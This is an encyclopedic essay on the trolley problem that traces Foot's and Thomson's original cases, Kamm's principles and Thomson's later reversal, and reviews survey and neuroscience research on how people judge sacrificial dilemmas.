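# The trolley problem: origins, variants, experiments and use in machine ethics

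## What is the trolley problem and where did it come from?

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several. In its best-known form, a runaway trolley, or tram, is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A passer-by can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think he may throw the switch. In another version there is no switch, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this would be wrong, although it would also kill one person and save five. The problem is to find a moral difference between the two acts, or to show that one of these judgements is a mistake.

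Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, wrote the first version of the trolley problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named it in 1976. The problem matters to moral theory mainly because of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Consequentialists can count lives and treat both acts alike. People who hold deontological views, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcome, need to say which acts those are, and they can't just answer "killing" if turning the trolley is permissible. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, likens the cases to scientific experiments because philosophers make them artificial on purpose, so that one theory permits what a rival forbids.

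### Foot's question about abortion

Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* appeared in the *Oxford Review* in 1967, the year Parliament legalised abortion in Great Britain. The tram example takes up only a few lines. Foot was examining the doctrine, which Catholic writers used to tell permissible from impermissible operations on pregnant women, and she asked whether anyone who gave it up would have to accept that only the amount of harm matters.

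The principle, the doctrine of double effect, distinguishes what a person intends, which includes both his end and his chosen means, from further effects he only foresees. Under Foot's definition, a person may sometimes bring about, as a foreseen side effect, what he may not directly intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to defend killing an attacker in self-defence. The entry also lists four conditions from the Catholic tradition: the act itself must be good or neutral; the agent must not will the bad effect; the bad effect must not be the means to the good one; and the good must be large enough to make up for the bad. So a person can hold the doctrine without excusing every death that is merely foreseen. Foot's own example is merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and who were murderers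 even though they did not aim at anyone's death.

In obstetrics the doctrine gave results that many non-Catholics found perverse. A surgeon could remove the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman, because the death of the fetus was a side effect. He could not crush a child's skull during labour, even if the mother would otherwise die, because that counted as directly intending the child's death. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that, strictly, the child's death is not a means to saving the mother in this case either. Foot thought this reading would make nonsense of the doctrine. She imagined cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. If they blew him up with dynamite, they could hardly claim that they meant only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death. She admitted that defenders of the doctrine would have trouble saying how close a harm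 must be to the means before it counts as part of the plan, but she set that difficulty aside and made the best case for the doctrine.

### The driver and the judge

Philippa Foot compared two cases. In the first, a judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a certain crime. Nobody knows who committed it, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses.

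This is the Driver case. Foot wrote that we should say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer for the one man. But she was puzzled about why the judge may not reason in the same way, when most of us would be appalled if he did. She noted that the corruption of justice cannot be the whole answer, since we are still horrified if a private individual kills the innocent man and passes him off as the criminal.

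According to the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because the driver does not intend anyone's death, while the judge needs his victim to die. If the man on the track found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not jump down and finish him off with a crowbar. Foot saw that this answer appeals partly because a man on a track might escape, while a man whom a judge is determined to hang will not. She therefore treated all the deaths as certain, to test the role of intention alone.

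Two more pairs of examples seemed to favour the doctrine. Doctors with a scarce drug may withhold it from one patient who needs all of it and give a fifth to each of five others, but they may not kill a man to make a serum from his body that would save several people. If we could rescue either five men or one man from torture, we should rescue the five, but we may refuse to torture one man when a tyrant threatens to torture five unless we do. A believer in double effect can say that only the serum-maker and the torturer aim at harm to an innocent person.

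### Foot's own explanation

Foot had once thought these arguments conclusive. By 1967 she believed that the doctrine seemed plausible because of a related distinction, between what a person does and what he allows to happen. Causing a death is not the same as intending it, since someone can let a rival die because he wants him dead, while the tram driver kills the man on the track without wanting to.

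Foot then connected doing and allowing with two kinds of duty. Negative duties are duties not to injure people, for example by killing or robbing them, while positive duties are duties to help them. She extended the second term to include acts of charity that nobody strictly owes. Negative duties are generally stricter. Foot thought there was something wrong with most of us for letting people in poor countries starve, but she took it as obvious that sending them poisoned food would be a different matter. She then used this distinction to re-examine the cases.

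| Case | The duties in conflict | Foot's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | Not to injure five; not to injure one | He should steer towards the one |
| Judge | To help the hostages; not to injure the innocent man | He may not frame the man |
| Scarce drug | To help five; to help one | The five should get it |
| Serum | To help several; not to injure one | Doctors may not kill the one |
| Tyrant's threat | To help five; not to injure one | We may refuse to torture the one |

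The driver will injure somebody whichever track he takes, so the only reasonable course is to injure as few people as he can. If the judge does nothing, he will fail to bring aid but will injure nobody. He could bring aid only by injuring someone himself, so the reasoning that justifies the driver's choice does not apply to him.

Foot's account and double effect give the same answer in every case so far, so she needed one where they differ. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect that helps no one, like the death on the tram track, and the numbers are the same. Foot nevertheless thought it clear that the hospital may not go ahead, and remarked that the dead man's relatives would presumably win if they sued. Her account rules out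 making the gas because the hospital would be injuring one person to aid others.

A defender of double effect can reply that the doctrine says only that killing as a side effect is sometimes permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as a common misreading to think that a lack of intention is enough. The gas case is compatible with this modest version, but it shows that the doctrine cannot explain why the driver may act and the hospital may not. Once a second principle explains that difference, we need double effect much less. Foot concluded that intention plays a "quite subsidiary role", but she did not dismiss it altogether. If we let a beggar starve because we want his body for research, we injure him only by withholding food, and she conceded that our aiming at his death does seem relevant.

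Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic and a friend of Foot's, disputed one of Foot's premises in *Who is Wronged?* (1967), a reply published in the same issue as Foot's paper. She denied that the doctor must give the scarce drug to the five. If he gives it all to the one patient instead, none of the five can claim that he owed it to them, so he has wronged nobody. She accepted that saving more people is a good reason for acting, but denied that a man acts badly if he does not make it his reason. Her objection concerns choices about whom to help, so it does not apply to the driver, who must kill somebody.

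Foot reached definite conclusions about abortion only in the easier cases. If mother and child will both die unless a surgeon kills the child, she thought he may do so by any method, and she saw the fact that an absolute ban on intentional killing forbids even this as a great objection to the ban. If an operation can save either one but not both, she thought it better to save one than neither, and probably the mother. The worst case is the one in which the mother will die without the operation but the child could then be born safely. Foot thought that if the fetus has the rights of an adult or a child, the Catholic verdict against operating might be correct, though for a different reason than the one given, because in general we may not kill one innocent person to rescue another. She did not say whether the fetus has those rights. She also did not claim that it is always wrong to injure one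 person to help others, regardless of how many would be helped. She claimed only to have shown that a person can reject double effect without letting the size of the evil decide every case.

### Thomson's bystander

Thomson separated the tram case from the debate about abortion. In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), she compared Edward, the driver of a trolley, with David, a transplant surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy person. She asked why Edward may turn the trolley when David may not operate, called this "a lovely, nasty difficulty", and named it the trolley problem in honour of Foot's example. Mahon (2021) points out in *Murderer At The Switch* that Foot had never directly contrasted the tram case with killing a man for his body. Thomson's verdict on the driver was also weaker than Foot's, since she thought that he may turn the trolley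 but not that he must.

Thomson's 1976 paper used the case of Frank, a passenger on a trolley whose driver has died of shock, to object to Foot. Thomson sharpened the objection in *The Trolley Problem* (1985) by moving the person who must choose off the trolley. In this Bystander case, you are strolling by the track when the trolley's brakes fail and the driver faints. If you throw a switch beside you, the trolley will kill one workman on the side track, and if you don't, it will kill five on the main track.

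Thomson contrasted this with the Transplant case. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he refuses. Everyone to whom Thomson had put the case said that the surgeon may not operate, just as everyone had said that the driver may turn his trolley. Foot would explain that the surgeon may not operate because killing one is worse than letting five die, while the driver may turn because killing five is worse than killing one. Thomson argued against this explanation.

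1. If Foot's explanation is right, killing one person is so much worse than letting five die that nobody may kill one in order to avoid letting five die.
2. A bystander who throws the switch kills the one.
3. A bystander who leaves the switch alone does not kill the five. He lets them die.
4. So if Foot's explanation is right, the bystander may not throw the switch.
5. But he may throw it.
6. So Foot's explanation is wrong, and it cannot be what makes it wrong for the surgeon to operate.

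The argument depends almost entirely on step 5, for which Thomson offered little support besides her own conviction. She granted that the driver has a responsibility for the trolley that the bystander lacks, and that some people feel more discomfort about the bystander's case. She abandoned the step in 2008. Step 3 is stronger, although she admitted that it is hard to say why a driver who just sits there kills the five while a bystander who just stands there does not.

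Thomson also found a difficulty in Foot's comparison of killing five with killing one. Suppose the surgeon's five patients are dying because he poisoned them, hoping to inherit, and he now repents. If he does not operate, he will have killed five people, and if he does, he will have killed only one. He still may not cut up the young man. A defender of Foot can answer that the driver is choosing between two killings now, whereas the surgeon has already poisoned the five. Thomson accepted this answer for the driver, but it does not explain why a bystander may turn the trolley, since he has killed nobody and will kill nobody if he walks on.

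Mahon writes that Foot would have forbidden the bystander to throw the switch. The principles of her 1967 paper do point that way, but Foot did not accept that verdict. Her later essay *Killing and Letting Die* considers a man who could switch the points and send a runaway tram towards one person instead of five, and she agreed that it seems he should. Her reason was that he diverts a fatal sequence and does not start a new one. Similarly, we may divert a flood towards an area where fewer people will drown, but may not start a flood to put out a fire. This distinction preserves her judgement about the hospital gas, but it also means that the strictness of negative duties does not settle the bystander's case without a further rule about diverting threats.

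The Footbridge case, which Thomson called Fat Man in 1985, also appeared in the 1976 paper. You are standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. If you shoved him into the trolley's path, his body would stop it before it reached the five. Everyone Thomson had asked said that you may not push him. The case removes the hospital and the surgeon's professional duties, which might have influenced people's reactions to Transplant. The agent also faces the same choice as the bystander, between killing one and letting five die, so the distinction between killing and letting die cannot explain why the verdicts differ. Thomson tried to explain the difference by how each agent redirects the threat and which rights he infringes in doing so.

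### What the name has covered

By 1985 Thomson was using "the trolley problem" differently than she had in 1976, applying it to the contrast between the bystander and the surgeon. She called this a "first cousin" of Foot's problem about the driver. Kamm records that in later work Thomson used the name only for the contrast between the bystander's switch and the footbridge. Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, reports that Thomson regretted having "muddied the water" but did not think it had done any real harm.

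How the trolley problem is defined affects what counts as a solution. An account that distinguishes the driver from the surgeon solves the 1976 problem but may not solve the later ones. Kamm, who prefers a broad definition, adds a case that neither Foot nor Thomson had considered, in which the driver can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge in front of it. He would be killing one instead of killing five, which Foot's account seems to allow, but Kamm thinks it is plainly wrong. For her, the problem is to explain what the constraint against harming people for a greater good amounts to if it permits turning a trolley. Lillehammer notes that the critic Barbara Fried uses the phrase more loosely, for a style of moral philosophy that relies on schematic cases with a few options and fixed outcomes.

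In popular culture, the name usually means a single choice. David Edmonds told the story for general readers in *Would You Kill the Fat Man?* (2013). The American television comedy *The Good Place* devoted an episode to the problem, in which a demon puts an ethics professor aboard a real trolley. It first aired on 19 October 2017 and won a Hugo Award for science fiction, according to SF Encyclopedia's *The Good Place*. Internet memes and a party game called *Trial by Trolley* mostly vary who is on the tracks, from pop stars to a boy and his dog. Thomson was most interested in why one trade of lives is acceptable and another is not, as Philosophy Talk's *Judith Jarvis Thomson* (2025) observes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Grab your moral compass* describes the problem as a choice between letting a train run over five people and diverting it towards one, which omits the case where the trade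 is unacceptable and so the contrast that needed explaining. Some accounts also get the history wrong. Philosophy Talk's *Put Your Best Foot Forward* says that Foot's original scenario had a switch and that she warned the choice was not so simple, but she wrote about a driver and had no doubt what he should do. Even Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, dates the footbridge case to 1987, eleven years after Thomson published it.

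## Can a principle explain why the switch may be thrown but the man may not be pushed?

After rejecting Foot's explanation, Thomson thought that rights must be part of the reason why a bystander may throw the switch but may not push a man off a footbridge. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had said that rights "trump" utilities, meaning that nobody may infringe a person's right merely because more good would come of it. So perhaps the surgeon in the Transplant case would infringe the young man's right to life, while the bystander infringes no right of the workman on the side track.

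Thomson doubted that anyone could show that the bystander does not infringe the workman's right to life by turning the trolley. If the main track were empty and the bystander turned the trolley onto the workman, he would plainly infringe that right. Anyone who thinks the workman loses the right when five people need saving has to explain why the young man keeps his when five patients need organs. Answering that turning the trolley is permissible would be circular, because that is the judgement that needs explaining. Thomson therefore supposed that the bystander does infringe the workman's right and wrongs him, though permissibly. This would also explain why some people feel uneasy about turning the trolley.

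### Redirecting a threat

Thomson's 1985 solution concerns the way in which the agent saves the five. He may kill one person to save them if he meets two conditions:

1. He makes the thing that already threatens the five threaten the one person instead.
2. The means by which he does this do not themselves infringe any stringent right of that person.

The bystander meets both conditions. The trolley will kill somebody whatever he does, and he only makes it kill fewer people. Turning a trolley onto a side track does not in itself wrong the man standing there, who would have no complaint if it somehow missed him. The surgeon fails condition 1, because the threat to his patients is organ failure and he does not redirect that threat to the young man. Manufacturing the gas in Foot's hospital case is impermissible for the same reason. But if lethal fumes were already drifting towards a room of five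 patients, Thomson thought we could deflect them into a room with one. On the footbridge, the agent does make the trolley threaten one man instead of five, but he does so by toppling the man off the bridge, which would infringe the man's rights even if it did him no harm.

Suppose the agent only wobbles the handrail the man is leaning on. This seems to meet condition 2, because wobbling a handrail wrongs nobody. Thomson replied that an agent's means include everything he must succeed in doing to bring the threat onto the one person, and the wobble works only if it topples the man. She added the word "stringent" because people told her that a bystander could still turn the trolley if he had to use the workman's nailfile without permission to work the switch. The same people disagreed about a mayor who has promised hospital patients that no trolley will ever run on the disused track where they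 picnic. Thomson was surprised that some of them thought the mayor could turn a trolley onto one patient to save five people.

These conditions fit most people's judgements about the basic cases, but Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should exempt only the redirecting of threats. Condition 2 also depends on a fine distinction between the results of an act and the steps in carrying it out. The bystander infringes a very stringent right, the right to life, but he does so as a result of turning the trolley and not as a step in turning it. A critic could fairly ask why this should matter so much when the victim dies either way.

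### The Loop case

Another common explanation is that whoever pushes the man uses him. Thomson connected this idea with Kant's rule that we must never treat a person only as a means. She proposed testing for it by asking whether the agent could still save the others if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The surgeon could not, so he would be using the young man. The bystander could still save the five by turning the trolley, so he does not use the workman.

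Thomson then gave a case in which this test goes wrong. In the Loop case, the side track loops back to the main track, so a trolley on it would reach the five from the other direction. If the bystander turns the trolley, the five survive only because the man on the side track is heavy enough to stop it. If that man vanished, the bystander could not save them, so by Thomson's test the bystander uses him just as the surgeon uses the young man. Yet she thought the bystander may turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference.

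If Thomson is right that the bystander may turn the trolley, the case also counts against double effect. The plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so the bystander seems to intend this as his means. Thomson's own two conditions still allow the bystander to act, since he redirects an existing threat and turning the trolley is not in itself an infringement.

Norcross (2008) reports in *Off Her Trolley?* that the philosopher Henry Richardson disagrees with Thomson and thinks the bystander may not turn the trolley in the Loop case, a view that would leave intact a simple ban on using people. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, observes that most moral philosophers who have given a view side with Thomson. In the psychologist Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test, about 90 per cent of respondents accepted throwing the switch in the ordinary case and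 about 90 per cent rejected pushing the man, but they split roughly evenly on a case modelled on the Loop.

Their answers also depend on which case they have just considered. In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that people rate turning the trolley in the Loop case as less permissible after considering pushing a man than after considering the ordinary switch. Liao and colleagues argue that this undermines the case's value as evidence. If so, Thomson's objection to double effect is much weaker, and philosophers have less reason to design principles that allow the bystander to act.

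### Triple effect

Kamm agrees with Thomson about the Loop case. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she tried to reconcile that judgement with the idea behind double effect by proposing a doctrine of triple effect. The doctrine distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect, which involves intending it, from acting because the effect will occur, which need not involve intending it.

In Kamm's example, you want to throw a party to have fun, but you would not throw it if you had to clean up alone afterwards. You foresee that your friends will feel indebted and help you. You throw the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Kamm concludes that you do not intend this effect, even though you would have called off the party without it.

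Kamm applies the same reasoning to the Loop case. The bystander's initial problem is that a trolley is coming at the five from the front. Turning it solves that problem but creates another, since the trolley will now come round at them from behind. He turns it because it will hit the man and so stop before it reaches the five, but he does not turn it in order to hit the man. In support, Kamm points out that if the trolley were going to jump over the man, the bystander need not be willing to give it an extra push so that it hit him. He could even turn the trolley and then try to get the man out of the way.

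In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, Liao doubts that the party host and the person at the switch are alike. The host could plausibly aim only to have fun, but it is implausible that the person at the switch aims only to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front. A trolley from behind would also kill them, and the person wants it not to hit them at all. Liao also objects to Kamm's evidence about intention. In Liao's example, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray at a party, and you notice that it contains nuts that will kill him. You pass it, although you had not been looking for a way to kill him and would not try again if he decided not to eat. You still clearly intend his death, so the bystander's unwillingness to give the trolley an extra push is weak evidence about what he intends.

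Liao further questions whether the distinction matters morally. If you invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant because you expect him to insist on paying, you take advantage of his wealth, even if you invite him in order to enjoy his company. The objection about the bystander's aim seems the most damaging, because if the bystander faces only one problem, hitting the man is how he solves it. Otsuka notes that Kamm herself did not endorse triple effect without qualification. He very much doubts that anyone can distinguish the Loop case from toppling a man off a bridge, and he agrees with the philosopher John Martin Fischer that it cannot matter morally whether we send a train to the right or upward to reach its victim.

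### Kamm's principle of permissible harm

Kamm's other proposal concerns causes instead of intentions. In her Tanner Lectures, she starts from a case in which a bystander cannot turn the trolley but can send a second trolley to knock it away from the five. On its way, the second trolley will run over someone. His death helps nobody, so the bystander neither uses him nor intends his death, but Kamm thinks it would be wrong to send the second trolley.

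Kamm argues that the difference lies in how the good and the harm are connected. When a trolley turns away from five people who face no other danger, their being safe consists in its moving away and is not an effect of it. She calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of the turning. The second trolley is a mere means, since it has to cause the first one to move before anyone is safe, and it kills a person itself.

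Suppose the five are on a large turntable, and a bystander can swing them out of the trolley's path, but their presence in the safe area would cause a rockslide that kills one person. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the turntable. If she is right, Thomson's condition 1 is too narrow, because the rocks that kill the one never threatened the five.

Kamm's principle of permissible harm generalises from these cases. Roughly, we may harm some people to save more if the harm results from the greater good, from a component of it, or from means that have such a good as their noncausal flip side. We may not do so if a mere means to the good directly causes the harm, or if the harm is itself a mere means, as it is when the man is pushed off the footbridge. Because the first prohibition covers only direct causes, the principle can permit using a harmless gas that cures five patients but shifts the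 air currents, so that germs already in the room reach someone else and kill him. Kamm suggests that permissible acts substitute one person for others as the victim of harm, while impermissible acts subordinate him to them.

The Loop case needs an extra step, because turning the trolley does not by itself make the five safe. Kamm asks us to set aside any new threat that the turning creates. The five are then free of everything that threatened them before, and hitting the man only sustains this state. She contrasts this with the Tractor case, in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. If turned, the trolley will hit a person, and this will stop the tractor. The tractor threatens the five whether or not we turn the trolley, so hitting the person has to produce their safety, not just sustain it. Her principle therefore implies that we may not turn the trolley in this case.

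Norcross finds this way of dividing up threats arbitrary. Suppose a very large person is about to cross the track, and we can save the five only by speeding up the trolley so that it hits him and stops. If a trolley from the front and a trolley from behind count as different problems, then trolleys at different speeds could too. Speeding up the trolley would then free the five from their original problem, and Kamm's principle would seem to allow it.

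Kamm herself raises a counterexample, Tractor Case II. The trolley again kills one person on the side track, but his death plays no part in stopping the tractor. The trolley presses a switch as it turns away, and that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley seems permissible, but the principle does not permit it, because the five still face the tractor when the trolley turns and their safety is therefore not the flip side of the turning. Kamm responds that turning the trolley at least frees the five from something that would have killed them, which makes it more than a mere means. She would keep the stricter requirement for cases in which the victim's being hit produces the good. This amendment gives the verdicts she wants but makes the principle harder to derive from a simple idea such as substitution.

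### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson changed her mind and concluded that the bystander may not throw the switch, and that philosophers had therefore been trying to explain something false. She argued from a case with another side track, on which the bystander himself is standing.

1. The bystander can let the five die, turn the trolley onto a workman, or turn it onto himself.
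2. If he wants to do a good deed and can pay its cost himself, he may not make someone else pay. So he may not turn the trolley onto the workman.
3. Morality does not require him to give up his life, so he may let the five die.
4. In the ordinary Bystander case he cannot turn the trolley onto himself. But if he would not have done so anyway, he cannot decently regard himself as entitled to make the workman pay.
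5. So he may not throw the switch in the ordinary case either.

Thomson argued that even a bystander who would have sacrificed himself may not turn the trolley, because the workman need not be so altruistic and has not consented. She thought the driver may turn it, because he will unjustly kill five people if he does not. This restores Foot's explanation, but it removes the contrast between the switch and the footbridge, since on this view both acts are wrong. Thomson suggested that people accept throwing the switch only because turning a trolley seems a less drastic assault than pushing someone. Kamm replied that sending in the second trolley also only involves turning a trolley, and she doubted that people would accept it.

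Kamm also rejects step 2. She thinks we may impose some harms on others that we would not accept ourselves and that nobody has a duty to volunteer for. A bystander may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, even if he would not use a shield that sent the trolley towards him. If five people are drowning, he may keep a life preserver that he needs himself, but he may throw them a spare one even when one other person wants it. A defender of Thomson could reply that the life preserver case involves only letting someone die, but Kamm argues that our unwillingness to accept a harm ourselves cannot explain why killing would be different.

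Kamm's more serious objection concerns the driver. Thomson relied on the principle that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead. This would require the driver to topple a man off a bridge if he had no other way to avoid running over the five. Kamm again thinks he may not. If she is right, we still need to explain why the driver may turn the trolley onto one person but may not topple one off a bridge, even if the bystander may do neither.

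Kamm thinks Thomson's conclusion has a stronger argument than the one Thomson gave. Suppose a trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it onto one person, or turn it so that it blocks the path he needs to rescue five others. Kamm thinks he should block the path, letting five die instead of killing one. This raises the question of why he may kill one to save five in the ordinary case. Kamm tentatively answers that people in a trolley's path have a complaint about being hit, while people who merely lose optional help do not.

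Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, argues against step 4. Suppose you would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five people. You could not decently think yourself entitled to blacken someone else's toenail, but you still ought to do it if that is the only way to save them. Likewise, a president who dodged the draft may be badly placed to impose one, but whether it is wrong for him to do so depends on the reasons for and against a draft. Shaver thinks Thomson has found a flaw in the bystander's character and mistaken it for a reason against his act. As for consent, everyone already knew that the workman had not agreed to die, and most people still thought the bystander could turn the trolley.

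William FitzPatrick made a different objection in 2009, which Shaver reports. He argued that if Thomson is relying on other cases where it is wrong to impose a sacrifice on someone else, these do not settle what we may do when the harm is a side effect of diverting a threat. If she is relying on respect for the workman as an equal, another account of respect allows the bystander to act. Shaver replies on her behalf that she needs neither, only our agreement about the three-option case. In a later essay, which Lillehammer summarises, FitzPatrick bases the permission to turn the trolley on reasonable norms for sharing the risk of innocent deaths in public places.

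Surveys suggest that this agreement is limited. In *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, Di Nucci cites a study by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser in which 43 per cent of respondents said that a person with Thomson's three options should turn the trolley onto the workman, 38 per cent said he should sacrifice himself, and about 19 per cent said he should do nothing. Di Nucci thought it better to test whether the three-option case changes people's minds about the ordinary one, so he surveyed 152 people. Of those who saw the ordinary case first, 67 per cent said they should flip the switch. The figure was 39 per cent among people who had first considered sacrificing themselves, and 56 per cent among people who had first seen three options without self-sacrifice.

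Di Nucci takes this as support for Thomson, but the last group had only 32 people, so its difference from the self-sacrifice group may be due to chance. He also asked what people should do, and someone who thinks turning the trolley is permissible but optional could reasonably answer "nothing".

### Can intricate cases test a principle?

Kamm compares trolley cases to scientific experiments and uses them to test principles. She proposes a principle that fits some judgements, looks for a case where it gives the wrong answer, and revises it. If a principle survives, she asks whether it expresses something morally important. She advises philosophers to examine their own judgements closely instead of surveying everyone's.

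Norcross, a consequentialist, compares the results to Ptolemaic astronomy, which kept adding epicycles to fit the appearances. He reports that Kamm's argument depends on some judgements that almost nobody he has asked shares. In one of her cases, a bystander has already turned a trolley from five people towards three, and can now turn it again towards one person whom it could not have reached at first. Kamm thinks the bystander may not turn it again, but everyone Norcross asked about the case thought it obvious that he may.

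He also argues that such judgements are fragile, using a case from the philosopher Peter Unger. A bystander can stop a trolley from killing six people by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. Norcross gave half of each class this choice and two other ways to save the six, one of which would kill three people and the other two. Between 75 and 85 per cent of these students said using the man was at least permissible. The other half could only use the man or do nothing, and in every class but one, a majority of them said using him was wrong. Yet all the students said the extra options made no moral difference.

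Training in philosophy does not seem to prevent order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recall their earlier finding that the order of the cases affects professional philosophers' judgements no less than other people's. *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) found that the shift mostly affects acts that people normally accept, and only right after a case in which they reject the act. This makes the permission to throw the switch, which Thomson gave up, less secure than the ban on pushing.

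Norcross's deeper objection is that Kamm gives too much weight to causal routes. He imagines a version of the Tractor case in which the trolley kills a man on the side track, and the man's severed head rolls down a slope and stops the tractor. It would be strange if a bystander were allowed to turn the trolley when there was no tractor, but not when there was one that the head would stop. Kamm can answer that causal routes matter because they determine whether we subordinate one person to others. Norcross thinks that appealing to respect and inviolability is only another way of stating the preference for certain routes, although he admits that he has no conclusive argument against it.

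Other critics object to trolley cases in general. Crain (2023), in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*, argues that the method ignores most of moral life by concentrating on high-stakes decisions. Crain also argues that although the cases leave the agent anonymous, readers fill in the details and imagine a standard moral agent, which excludes many real people. The third objection is that the cases present decisions as isolated, uninfluenced and fully self-aware, which few real decisions are.

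Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, reply that philosophers mostly use such cases as counterexamples to particular beliefs, not as models of ordinary choices. A drug trial doesn't resemble a consultation with a patient, but its results help doctors treat patients. Extreme cases can also make a point easier to see. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens an empty one, and many people wrongly think there is no reason to switch to the remaining door. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones, the advantage of switching is obvious. As for anonymity, a reader who pictures a particular kind of surgeon in the Transplant case can still see that killing one patient to save five would be wrong.

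This is a good answer to Crain, but it helps Kamm less. Stoner and Swartwood require an effective counterexample to be broadly accessible and uncontroversial, and they consider it a misuse of the method to rely on judgements that framing has made unreliable. The Transplant and Footbridge cases come close to meeting this standard, so they are good evidence against the simple rule that we may always kill one to save five. The Loop case does not meet it, because people divide about evenly on it. Kamm needs judgements about even more intricate cases to choose between versions of her principle.

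## What do people's answers show about moral judgement?

Philosophers use judgements about trolley cases to test moral principles, while psychologists study how people make those judgements. Nearly everywhere psychologists have looked, more people would throw the switch than push the man, but the share who would push varies widely.

The largest survey ran on a website built mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70,000 visitors' answers to three trolley cases. On average across countries, 81 per cent chose to throw the switch, 72 per cent to turn the trolley in the Loop case, and 51 per cent to push the man off the footbridge. The three choices ranked in the same order in every country.

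The last figure is surprisingly high, given that everyone Thomson asked rejected pushing. Awad and colleagues note that younger people seem to accept such sacrifices more often, and that their respondents were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who gave personal details, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. The ranking of the cases is therefore much better established than the percentages.

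Psychologists call an answer "utilitarian" if it accepts one death to prevent more, whatever the person's reasons. Americans gave many more such answers than people in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues also found more of them in countries where people can easily form new relationships, and suggest that people elsewhere avoid opinions that could make them seem untrustworthy to their existing friends. This correlation came mostly from differences among Asian countries. Results from small communities vary. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, cites a study in which indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua favoured utilitarian answers less than Canadians did, but *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance of them in a farming population in Nicaragua.

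Professional philosophers also distinguish the two cases. In autumn 2020, 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed an online survey. On the switch case, 63 per cent favoured throwing the switch and 13 per cent opposed it. Only 22 per cent favoured pushing the man, while 56 per cent opposed it. The rest gave some other answer. The simplest form of consequentialism requires pushing, but fewer respondents accepted or leaned towards pushing (382) than consequentialism (532).

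Awad and colleagues think that a universal pattern should be explained by basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they gave no evidence for this. Different cultures might share a norm against pushing people to their deaths. To choose between these explanations, psychologists need to know how people reach their answers, which surveys of final answers can't show on their own.

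### Greene's dual-process theory

Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, thinks that two processes compete in moral judgement, a view called the dual-process theory. The thought of pushing a man to his death triggers an automatic emotional response against it, while slower, controlled reasoning about the number of lives saved favours pushing. The thought of throwing a switch triggers a much weaker emotional response, so the reasoning usually prevails.

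Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) presented the first evidence for it in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. In each of two experiments, nine participants judged 60 dilemmas while lying in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the act would foreseeably do serious bodily harm to particular people, other than by deflecting an existing threat onto them. The footbridge case was personal, and the switch case was impersonal.

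In both experiments, personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. Participants who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than those who rejected it, as if they had to overcome an initial response. The scans alone are weak evidence, because the samples were small and the same areas are active in other tasks. The reaction times mattered more because they seemed to show the two processes in conflict.

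In *A Reanalysis of the Personal/Impersonal Distinction in Moral Psychology Research* (2009), McGuire, Langdon and colleagues showed that the reaction-time effect was an artifact of a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the act, such as one about a teenage mother who wants to kill her unwanted baby. These fast rejections lowered the average time for "no", and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed such dilemmas. Greene accepted this in a reply the same year, but argued that his theory no longer depended on the effect, relying instead on studies of brain damage and mental distraction.

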